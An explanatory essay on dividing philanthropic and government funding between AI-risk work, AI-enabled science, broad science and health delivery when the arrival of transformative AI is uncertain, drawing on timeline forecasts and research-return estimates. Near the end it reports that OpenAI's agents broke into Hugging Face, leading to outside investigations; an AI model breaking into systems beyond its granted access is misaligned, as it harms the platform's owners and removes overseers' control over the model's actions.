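# Dividing Research and Health Funding Between AI and Everything Else When the Date of Transformative AI Is Unknown

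## What is the choice, and why does the date of transformative AI matter?

Foundations and governments divide limited budgets among causes that produce results at very different speeds. Advanced artificial intelligence makes the division harder because it may be dangerous and may also greatly speed up research, and nobody knows when either might happen. The problem is therefore partly one of economics, which has an old rule for splitting a budget, and partly one of forecasting, which has so far produced dates decades apart.

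A foundation with 100 million dollars to commit in 2027 might be considering four proposals. *AI-risk work* is technical safety research, governance and preparation meant to prevent harm from advanced AI. For example, the foundation might pay a team to test whether new AI models could help someone build a weapon. *AI-enabled science* uses AI tools, computing, datasets and automated laboratories to speed up research in other fields. One example is a robotic laboratory that screens antibiotics. *Broad science* is research funded to answer its own field's questions, with no requirement that it use or study AI. A long study of how malaria parasites become resistant to drugs would qualify. *Health delivery* gets existing treatments and prevention, such as bednets and vaccines, to people now.

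Describing this choice as "AI versus science", as people often do, hides most of what the board has to decide. The antibiotic laboratory belongs to both categories. The laboratory and the weapons-testing team both involve AI, but the laboratory relies on AI being useful while the testing team protects against its doing harm, and a donor could reasonably want a lot of one and none of the other. Health projects also differ, since the malaria study may need fifteen years before it saves anyone, while a bednet protects a child this season. If the board hears that powerful AI is coming sooner than it thought, it has reason to hurry the testing team and to doubt the fifteen-year study, but hardly any reason to change its mind about nets.

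### Splitting a budget

Since the board does not know which future it will get, it has to compare the *expected value* of each grant, which is the good the grant would do in each possible future, multiplied by the probability of that future and added up. How to divide the money depends on the *marginal return*, the good done by the next dollar rather than by the average dollar already spent. The rule is to move money from options with a low marginal return to options with a high one until the returns are equal.

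Here is a made-up example with two of the four options. Suppose AI-risk work initially yields 10 units of good per million dollars, and this falls by 0.1 units for every million already spent because the best teams are funded first. Health delivery yields 6 units per million at any scale this foundation could reach. The board should fund AI-risk work until 10 − 0.1*x* = 6, where *x* is the amount spent on it in millions. This gives *x* = 40, so the other 60 million should go to health delivery. AI-risk work averages 8 units per million over the first 40 million dollars, but the next dollar would do more good in health delivery because further AI-risk work would yield less than 6 units per million.

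If the board now concludes that powerful AI is further off, and lowers every AI-risk return by a fifth, the marginal return on AI-risk funding starts at 8 units, falls by 0.08 per million dollars, and reaches health delivery's 6 units at 25 million. So 15 million dollars moves to health delivery, and 25 million stays in AI risk. The same condition holds with four options. Every option that receives money ends at the same marginal return, and an option whose first dollar would do less than that gets nothing. The hard part is finding a common unit, because weighing a slightly smaller chance of catastrophe against malaria deaths averted takes a value judgment that no formula supplies.

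### What the date changes

*Transformative AI* means AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord uses roughly this threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* because many plans need to produce results before AI reaches it, and plans that mature later will probably be seriously disrupted. A person's *AI timelines* are their probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives, although in conversation people usually give only a single year.

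The date matters because every grant has a *lead time*, the years between spending the money and people benefiting. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he estimates takes about five years from planning to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so even if a book that comes too late is worth nothing, the project keeps about 80% of the value he would otherwise have given it. He had earlier thought there was no time left to write another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

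Some work will also get cheaper. If a laboratory would pay 5 million dollars in 2027 to have people label microscope images, and software could do the same job in 2030 for a tenth of the price, the board has to ask what three years of delay would cost. A child who needs a bednet in 2027 gets no help from a cheaper one in 2030. (Whether AI progress raises or lowers the value of other research, as its complement or its substitute, varies from case to case.)

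Safety methods lose most of their value if they arrive after the AI systems they were meant for. A higher chance of early transformative AI therefore strengthens the case for spending immediately on AI-risk work that can finish in time. It also weakens the case for safety projects with long lead times, such as founding a research field or training doctoral students. This gives the board a reason to change which AI-risk work it funds, as well as how much it spends on that work.

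### What forecasters expect

Several groups publish forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, regularly updates his with colleagues at the AI Futures Project, most recently in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a poll of a panel of experts and of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The website Metaculus pools its users' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) collects older surveys of AI researchers. Language models largely drafted this RAND report, and people then checked it. Many of these forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, a loose term for AI that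 matches people across most kinds of mental work.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
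| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown | Lifland and colleagues |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (superforecasters 2047) | Forecasting Research Institute |
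| Metaculus users, July 2026 | A "first general AI system" that meets the site's own criteria | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The same 2023 survey | Machines that could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers ("full automation of labour") | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |

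The medians in the last two rows come from the same survey but are 69 years apart, because one question asked about every task and the other about every occupation. Both asked what machines could feasibly do, not whether employers had adopted them, so wording alone can move a date by decades. Forecasts also differ in the stage they predict. Sarma and colleagues separate three: the first system with a capability exists, then firms put it to use, then productivity or national security visibly shifts. Electric power took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Software spreads much faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delays may be shorter for AI. Still, one person who expects AGI by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Metaculus users need criteria that someone can check, which makes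 the target narrower, and Sarma and colleagues think this pulls the dates earlier.

A funder needs more than one of these dates. AI-risk work has to be ready by the time dangerous capabilities first exist, which may be inside a single company. The malaria study stays useful for longer, because AI makes it redundant only once someone has used AI to develop a treatment, tested it and got it to patients.

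The newest evidence points towards early dates. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues infer from this a speed-up that they had considered less than 4% likely, even on their most aggressive model. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of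 the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

A board has several reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers only one company. It discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows down, although Anthropic's chief executive is publicly asking the industry to do so. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Even after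 an AI can run AI research, doubling the rate of progress in medicine or energy would take longer, though perhaps not much longer.

On the other hand, Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to think the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are somewhat late, especially since its panel answered before METR reported. The reason is weakened by Todd's focus on short-run AI progress, because a forecaster can misjudge that and still be right about how slowly hospitals and regulators change.

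### Why one year is a bad summary

Kokotajlo's distribution from earlier in 2026 peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, with a 10% chance of arrival within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord divided the same distribution by American presidential terms and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A plan for only the most likely term therefore covers about a third of the probability. Ord suspects that most people who hear "four years" take it to mean something like three to five. He recommends planning for the whole range, with some extra weight on early arrival as a hedge because the world is least prepared for it.

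Median forecasts also change faster than grants do. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" (an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant laying off all its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both changes happened within about three months. Even these forecasters allow for much later dates. In the AI Futures Project's August update, Brendan Halstead lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2035 from his model's figure of nearly 90% to 80%, largely to allow for factors the model omits.

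### Three scenarios for the arithmetic

The worked examples from here on assume a 25% chance of *early arrival* (transformative AI by the end of 2030), a 35% chance of *middle arrival* (2031 to 2040) and a 40% chance of *late arrival* (after 2040, or never). These weights are illustrative, not a forecast. They are close to Ord's distribution, and they imply much later arrival than the November dates from Lifland and colleagues and much earlier arrival than the dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

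If the 35% is spread evenly over its ten years, at 3.5 points a year, the median falls early in 2038. A research programme that produces results at the start of 2035 then has a 39% chance (25% plus four years at 3.5 points) that transformative AI arrives first. On the harsh assumption that its results would then be worthless, the programme keeps 61% of its value. A slower programme that produces results at the start of 2040 keeps 43.5%. A planner who treated 2038 as certain would wrongly count the faster programme at 100% and the slower one at zero.

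Readers who distrust the weights can substitute their own. Someone largely persuaded by the November update might choose 60%, 25% and 15%, and the programme due in 2035 would then keep 30% of its value. With weights of 5%, 20% and 75%, which are closer to the expert panel's view, it would keep 87%. The second figure is almost three times the first, a difference large enough to reorder grants of similar quality but not to put a poor project ahead of an outstanding one. A programme four times as good as its quickest rival, before any allowance for timing, would still be ahead if it kept only 30% of its value.

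## What do broad science and public health return if AI is left out of the calculation?

The board needs to know what a research programme is worth before any allowance for early AI. A programme that keeps 61% of its value after that allowance may still do more good than bednets, or it may have done far less good than bednets even before the allowance. Economists usually measure the return to research in dollars of extra output, while health delivery funders measure the cost of saving a life. Any comparison also has to allow for the chance that faster science does harm.

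### Putting a return on research

Research is hard to value because most of the benefit goes to people who did not pay for it. Competitors copy a new chip, customers gain more from it than they spend, and decades later somebody builds an industry on it. Economists have often estimated these benefits by studying one technology at a time. In 1958 Zvi Griliches found that research on hybrid corn had returned 7 dollars for every dollar spent. But few case studies cover failures, so together they may make research look better than it is.

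Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, get round this by treating the whole American economy as a single case. Imagine that the country stops all research for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research budget, but from then on it reaches every level of productivity a year late. The return on research is the value of the lost output divided by the saving:

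ρ = (*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*)

Here *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, *r* is the discount rate (how much less a dollar counts for each year it is delayed), and *x*/*y* is research spending as a share of GDP. With growth of 1.8% and a discount rate of 5%, a year's progress is worth 36% of a year's GDP. The research, including all the failed projects, costs 2.7% of a year's GDP, so each dollar spent on it returns 13.3 dollars.

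This baseline assumes that research causes all growth in income per person and that the benefits arrive immediately. Jones and Summers change such assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.3 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Costs include businesses' net investment in equipment and buildings | $5.3 |
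| Costs include all investment that raises capital per worker | $4.0 |
| Official statistics understate growth by 0.65 points a year | $18.1 |
| Benefits include longer lives, cautiously valued | $15.8 |

They settle on about 5 dollars as a conservative estimate and say it is difficult to get below 4. That is a little generous, because several of the downward corrections could apply together. With a 20-year delay and the fuller capital cost (discounted because firms buy the equipment late), the return falls to about 2.6 dollars. If half of all productivity growth would also have happened without this spending, it falls to 1.3. Research would still pay for itself, and the upward corrections would raise the figure again, but 5 dollars is better read as a reasonable central estimate than as a lower bound.

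These are also average returns, and the board needs marginal ones. To get from one to the other, Jones and Summers use a standard growth model in which productivity grows at the rate δ*A*^(θ−1)*L*^σ, where *A* is the level of productivity already reached, *L* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent σ describes how much more progress comes from adding researchers at the same time, and θ describes how far past discoveries help with new ones. The marginal return is then the average return multiplied by

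σ / (1 + (σ − θ)(*g* / *r*)).

Nobody has a good measurement of θ. If it is zero, matching America's actual growth requires σ to be 0.9, and the next dollar returns 9 dollars. If θ is 0.75, σ has to be about 0.23, so doubling research effort would speed up progress by only 17%. Even then, the next dollar returns 3.7 dollars. Both returns are based on the baseline estimate of 13.3 dollars. With the conservative estimate of 5 dollars, they fall to roughly 3.4 and 1.4 dollars.

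### Does government research do as well?

Jones and Summers's method lumps corporate product development together with university biology. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that it therefore cannot show whether government funding does better or worse than the average.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, used budget history to study that question. They examined every significant change since the Second World War in the research appropriations of five American agencies: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation. Congress may raise research budgets for reasons that also affect productivity, so they tried to isolate the changes that were largely unexpected and had little to do with other events in the economy. They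 then tracked productivity for up to 15 years.

*The Returns to Government R&D*, by Fieldhouse and Mertens, finds that when an increase in non-defence research funding raised the government's accumulated stock of research by 1%, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2%. The effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. Some of it was indirect, because state and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads after these increases. With the contribution of infrastructure subtracted, 1% more non-defence research capital raised output by about 0.06%. This capital averaged only 3.9% of GDP, so an extra dollar of it adds about $1.50 (0.06 divided by 0.039) to output every year. The paper's own estimates of the return, updated in December 2025, range from 140% to 210%, compared with 150% to 300% in an earlier version.

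This is better evidence about the return on the next dollar than the whole-economy calculation, because it comes from actual budget changes. It is less helpful for judging a medical grant. NASA received most of the additional money and the NIH the second-largest share, and business productivity barely reflects the benefit of a drug that keeps retired people alive. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite separate work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues in which NIH spending led to more private patents. That is encouraging, though more patents don't necessarily mean more lives saved. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no clear productivity gain from defence research within 15 years, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

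### How long the benefits take

A treated bednet protects a child from the first night and lasts about three years. Research can occasionally help people quickly too. Covid-19 vaccines reached the public within a year of the virus's identification, although they drew on decades of earlier work. Research usually takes much longer to produce benefits, and the delay grows the further the research is from a product.

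*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) estimates how long a basic discovery takes to become useful technology in a rich country, and then how long that technology takes to reach an average person in the world. Patents' citations of scientific papers and the timing of productivity gains after research spending both suggest about 20 years for the first stage. For the second, Clancy compares global averages with the United States' past. Global life expectancy in 2019 was 72.8 years, a level the United States had reached in 1976. Similar comparisons give an average lag of about 48 years for health and 60 for income, and he uses the midpoint, 54.

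| Step | Typical wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Product development to a new product | 3 years | Jones and Summers |
| Applied research to economic benefit | 6 years (cautiously, 10) | Jones and Summers |
| Basic research to economic benefit | 20 years (cautiously, 30) | Jones and Summers |
| US non-defence appropriations to higher productivity | 8–15 years | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| Basic discovery to average benefit worldwide | 74 years | Clancy |

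Clancy's 74-year average does not apply to every project. Clancy infers 54 of those years from how far the world trails rich countries in general, but a malaria drug developed for poor countries can reach them before they become rich. Health delivery programs aim to shorten much of that delay. A foundation that pays for both research and distribution can therefore expect faster results than the average, though it still has to wait for the science.

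### Bednets and research in the same unit

Clancy also offers a way to compare research with saving lives. On his scale, wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and a healthy year of life is worth 2 points at today's average income. An extra dollar for someone who earns $50,000 a year is worth 1/50,000 of a point. He uses that dollar as his benchmark, so a healthy year is worth 100,000 benchmark dollars.

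To value science, he compares the world as it is with one that pauses science for a year. He estimates that 30% of the value of new technology comes from inventions that cite science directly, and that a pause would eliminate half of that value. Another 50% comes from inventions that depend on science indirectly, and a fifth of that would be lost. Together, these losses equal a quarter of a year's technological progress. He thinks technological progress raises incomes by 1% a year, so a pause would eventually leave everyone 0.25% poorer. He also credits science with 56% of gains in life expectancy, so a pause would set health back by about seven months. Because these small losses would affect billions of people, he calculates that the average dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good as the benchmark dollar.

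This multiple is far above Jones and Summers's 13.3, mainly because Clancy includes health and benefits to the whole world, and values an extra dollar about three times as much for a person on the average global income as for someone on 50,000 dollars. The multiple rises to 331 in a simpler version of his model, in which lower death rates make the population grow faster forever. He prefers about 60, which seems right because forecasters expect population growth to slow and eventually stop.

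GiveWell, which evaluates charities by how much good they do per dollar, has for years estimated that its leading programmes save a life for several thousand dollars. If saving a life costs 5,000 dollars and adds 50 healthy years, those years are worth 5 million benchmark dollars on Clancy's scale, so the programme does about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. Discounting the later years at the 2% a year that he applies to science would lower this to about 640. Either way, a dollar of health delivery does roughly ten times as much good as the average dollar of science. Without the discount, health delivery would still do more good per dollar than science unless saving a life cost more than about 70,000 dollars.

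However, few foundations' grants resemble the average dollar spent on science. Suppose the long malaria study costs 10 million dollars. Spent on nets, the same money would save 2,000 lives at 5,000 dollars each. To match that, a study with a one-in-five chance of success has to save 10,000 lives when it succeeds. Malaria kills several hundred thousand people a year, so a good study could save that many, unlike one that merely adds to the literature. Improving how science works might do even better. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Clancy imagined spending a billion dollars a year to make the world's 360 billion dollars of science 10% more productive. At 70 dollars of benefit per dollar of science, that would yield about 2.5 trillion dollars of value a year. He made up the 10%, so the example shows how much such a programme could be worth, but it isn't evidence that anyone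 knows how to run one.

Clancy's figure of 69 already includes a discount for AI. He discounts future benefits by 2% a year for the chance that the world changes too much for past trends to apply, and 1.6 percentage points of that are for transformative AI. At that rate, a benefit 74 years away keeps 22% of its value. Discounting his figure again for the chance that AI arrives first would count much of the same risk twice.

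### Could faster science do harm?

Clancy ran the innovation policy programme at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, where some people worried that speeding up science in general would also speed up the discovery of weapons. He focuses on engineered viruses, which have so far taken scarce laboratory skills to make. AI could make those skills easier to acquire. He assumes that from about 2038 the world will be in a "time of perils", when small groups can design new viruses and everyone's yearly risk of dying is higher by a fixed amount, *d*. An extra year's worth of scientific progress brings both the benefits and the perils forward by a year.

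He introduces the trade-off with a family whose child is born just as the perils begin. One more year of science exposes the child to one more year of risk. If the child dies, the grandchild never lives either, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. The benefits come too late for the child, but they raise the grandchild's lifetime wellbeing by 0.125% through income and 0.261% through health. The gains equal the loss when *d* is about 0.2% a year, or 0.13% in his fuller model.

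For the actual risk, he relies on a 2022 forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts argued online before giving final answers. Up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts answered the questions he needed. They did not forecast *d* directly, so he derives the yearly risks from their answers.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly risk of death | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
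| Equivalent to another Covid-19 death toll like 2021's | Every 48 years | Every 2.5 years |
| Good done by a dollar of science, ignoring extinction | 68 times the benchmark | 48 times the benchmark |
| Yearly risk of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.0229% |
| Faster science does net harm if the future is worth more than | About 19,000 years of present world wellbeing | About 95 years of present world wellbeing |

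Both groups' estimates of the added risk of death are far below 0.13%. Leaving extinction aside, even the experts' forecast reduces the value of science by less than a third.

Extinction matters so much more because it also destroys whatever future would have followed. Clancy measures that future in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. His figures imply that a year of science is worth about 0.03 of such a year with the superforecasters' risks, and about 0.02 with the experts'. The expected loss from an extra year of peril is roughly the yearly extinction risk multiplied by the value of the future. If the future is worth 1,000 years, faster science gains 0.03 and loses only 0.0016 with the superforecasters' risk. With the experts' risk it gains 0.02 and loses 0.23, so it does about ten times more harm than good. The choice of forecasters changes the answer only if the future is worth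 between 95 and 19,000 years. Faster science is beneficial on both groups' risks below that range, and harmful on both above it.

Clancy thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth. The superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, and so perhaps understood the arguments best, put the risk of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, while those who predicted worst put it at 7%. Pessimism also seems to be partly temperament. The third of respondents most worried about AI put the chance of an asteroid or other natural disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.14%, while the least worried third put it at 0.01%. An earlier project asked specialists to forecast biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. Their forecasts added up to 1.2 attacks at the low end of their ranges and 5.4 at the high end, and one attack seems to have occurred.

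None of this is strong evidence. We can learn very little about extinction from a single decade with one attack, and predicting other forecasters' answers is a different skill from predicting pandemics. Benjamin Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. That is a reason for some doubt, because AI making expertise easier to get is central to the danger Clancy describes. Fourteen experts are also a small sample. Three in four seems a little high, though any particular number is hard to defend.

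Even if the experts are right about the danger, slowing science might not help. The necessary discoveries may already be in published papers, and AI may only need to make them usable. If so, a pause would give up the benefits of science without delaying the dangers. Clancy puts the chance of this at one half. Faster science could also shorten the dangerous period by producing defences sooner, and Clancy puts the chance of that at one half too. Researchers do move quickly when a threat is obvious. About 5% of new academic papers after May 2020, for example, concerned Covid-19. The experts in the tournament expected the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic to fall by nearly 70% in the second half of the century.

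He is less hopeful about another reply, that better-run science would make each dangerous year safer. A year's worth of better science would have to cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to make up for an earlier start to the perils, and he estimates a cut of about 0.26%.

Clancy's probabilities (a quarter, a half and a half) multiply to a 6% chance that faster science raises the risk of extinction by as much as the experts' forecasts imply. He concludes that science is very probably good for the world. He declines to multiply the 6% by the value of the future, because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. If one does multiply them, and ignores the chance that faster science makes people safer, the extinction risk outweighs the benefits of science once the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Many people value the future more highly than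 that. For them, a 94% chance that science does not raise the risk by that much is not enough to show that it is good on balance, and they have to rely, as Clancy does, on a judgment about how far to trust the model.

Clancy thinks funders can favour safe research over dangerous research to some extent, as Open Philanthropy does in biosecurity, but he doubts that anyone can do so reliably over decades. For example, demand for video games paid for the chips that later trained large language models. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that attempts to separate useful from harmful technology would break down within a decade. Funders cannot choose between fields at all when they support programmes that improve peer review or admit more scientists as immigrants.

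A foundation that picks individual grants has more control over this risk. A study of drug resistance in malaria parasites carries much less of it than research on making viruses more transmissible, and it would be odd to assume that both carry the average risk of science. For general improvements to science, Clancy recommends pursuing faster progress and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own budget.

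## Which areas are short of money, and how much should that count?

Most of the returns in the last section were averages, but the board needs to know the marginal return, or what its next dollar would achieve. Donors often guess this from an area's *neglectedness*, which is how little money the area receives relative to what it could use well. Earlier donors have usually picked the best projects, so a new donor should find better ones left in an area that few people have funded. Neglectedness is therefore imperfect evidence about the marginal return.

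### How fast do returns fall?

In the first section's example, the return to AI-risk work fell in a straight line, with a slope chosen for easy arithmetic. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed a more realistic curve. If an area has received *G* dollars in total, the value produced is, apart from a constant,

value = *w* × log *G*

where *w* is a weight for how much good progress in the area does and how readily money buys it. Each doubling of the money adds the same value, so going from 10 million to 20 million dollars does as much good as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. The marginal return is the slope of the curve, *w*/*G*. An area with a hundredth of another's money needs only a hundredth of its weight for the next dollar to do equal good in both.

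Suppose the board has 100 million dollars to divide between a small area that already has 200 million and a large one that has 20 billion, and it thinks that doubling the large area's funding would do 30 times as much good as doubling the small one's. The large area has 100 times as much funding, so the next dollar does 100/30, or 3.3, times as much good in the small area. Giving the small area the whole 100 million would lower that ratio only to 2.2, so the board should give it all of the money. The ratio would reach 1 once the small area had 667 million in total, so a government with 5 billion dollars to divide should put only about an eighth of it there.

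The logarithm comes from not knowing how hard problems are. If a cure might cost anything from a million dollars to a billion, each doubling of spending has roughly the same chance of producing it. Cotton-Barratt extends this argument from a single problem to areas that contain many, such as a research field or a campaign for several related laws. He cites drug approvals and the history of research progress as evidence.

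The rule fits health delivery less well, because Cotton-Barratt intends it for one-off problems, and health delivery repeats the same work, such as handing out bednets. Each net protects children at about the same cost until most of those at high risk have one, so the first section treated the return on health delivery as constant. Even in research, returns could diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. If marginal returns fell with the square root of funding, an area with a hundredth of the money would have only a tenfold advantage, and a thirtyfold difference in weight would then favour the larger area. Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, makes the general point that these curves differ in scale and shape, so the same past spending can imply different marginal returns in different areas.

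Returns to funding can also rise before they fall. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss how to do the most good, Feng gives the example of plant-based and cultivated meat, where producers are still learning and money for larger-scale production could make each later dollar more useful. Similarly, a half-built robotic laboratory can't screen any antibiotics. A twofold gap in funding is well within the formula's error, but a hundredfold gap is a good reason to investigate an area.

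### How much money does each area get?

Many of the available figures cover a single country, funder or company, so they are better suited to rough estimates of *w*/*G*, to within an order of magnitude, than to precise ones. For commercial AI investment, The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reports how much one developer raised in its stock-market listing, but the whole industry's investment must be much larger.

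Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a funder of AI-risk work. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that it is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of this goes to GiveWell's recommended health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The other half goes to AI safety, animal welfare and several other causes. Other donors, governments and the AI companies' own safety teams add an unknown amount to AI safety funding.

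The figure for AI-enabled science is even weaker. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Rethinking AI for Science Funding*, an article by two Google DeepMind employees, mentions a competition funded by Google's charitable arm, but that competition is a tiny part of the field. For government science, *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) gives a total for American federal research and development, which includes weapons development and leaves out every other country.

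Health aid has a similar problem. *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*, from the think tank Center for Global Development (CGD), gives a total for all American foreign aid, only part of which goes to health. Poor countries also pay for health themselves, and CGD's *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions* estimates how much.

| Area | Amount | Period | What the amount covers | Source |
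|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial AI investment | $93.5 billion | November 2026 | Anthropic's share sale only | The Straits Times |
| AI-risk work | Under $1 billion | 2026, projected | Coefficient Giving only | TNW |
| AI-enabled science, public and philanthropic | $30 million | One competition | One corporate donor | Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Government broad science | About $150 billion | Yearly, as of 2026 | All US federal research and development | Clancy and colleagues |
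| Health aid | About $50 billion | 2025 | All US foreign aid | CGD |
| Low-income governments' own health spending | About $12 billion | Yearly | About $17 per person | CGD |

American aid fell by about 25 billion dollars, from an average of about 75 billion a year in 2022 to 2024 to about 50 billion. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, puts the 2025 cuts at roughly 40 billion a year. The two figures may differ because agencies were still paying out older grants in 2025. If American aid were the only money, the smaller fall would make the next dollar worth 1.5 times as much. Other donors and local governments also pay, so the value of the next dollar has probably risen by less on average, though it could have risen by more in places that depended on American programmes.

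Errors of this size would not close the funding gap between AI-risk work and science. Even if AI-risk work receives 3 billion dollars a year from all sources, American federal research and development receives 50 times as much, using the figure of 150 billion that Clancy and colleagues give. By the logarithmic rule, the next dollar does more good in AI-risk work unless doubling the federal research budget would do more than 50 times as much good as doubling AI-risk funding. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is very unlikely could reasonably believe that it would. Discoveries also last, so *G* for a research field should include funding from past years, and governments have funded science heavily for decades.

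### Why is the money missing?

An area may be short of money because other funders looked at it and found little worth funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that those funders may know something a new donor does not. It recommends looking for causes that others neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the money would do. Malaria vaccines are a good example. As Berger points out in the Asterisk discussion, the people who need them cannot vote in American elections and have too little money to influence what drug companies develop.

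AI-risk work may be short of money for a similar reason. Developers earn money from what their models can do, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that industry therefore has too little incentive to deal with the risks. The institute's Caleb Watney told the science committee of the US House of Representatives that language models' performance had grown rapidly without equal progress in security or interpretability (the ability to understand what happens inside a model), and he blamed market failures.

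For this reason, *G* should count only money that pays for the same work. Suppose AI-risk work receives 1 billion dollars a year. If the board added the 93.5 billion from Anthropic's share sale to that figure, it would undervalue the next dollar for AI-risk work almost a hundredfold.

Companies pay for some safety work because customers want models that follow instructions and resist hackers. A grant for that work might only replace money a developer would have spent anyway. Independent scrutiny is harder to sell. In July 2026, OpenAI asked the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Coefficient had given Redwood 36.6 million dollars in November 2025, and Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that organisations like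 Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. He is hardly neutral, but his other observation, that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, supports his claim.

AI-enabled science attracts commercial money when somebody can sell the result. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Launch* lists three uses of AI that markets may neglect: repeating published studies to check them, testing treatments that nobody can patent, and doing basic neuroscience with no immediate product. A company that used AI to find unreliable studies would help everyone who depends on the literature, but could charge few of them. If a company paid for a trial showing that an old, unpatented drug worked against a different disease, its competitors could sell the drug too.

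Shared data has the same problem. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists built over decades. The two DeepMind employees writing for Renaissance Philanthropy want public and charitable money to build similar archives for genomics and materials. Their employer could use such archives for free, so a donor should ask whether technology companies would pay for them. They also report that science companies often need 5 to 10 million dollars to reach a first proof of concept, and that no single source of capital provides it. At that price, Google's 30-million-dollar competition could support three to six companies.

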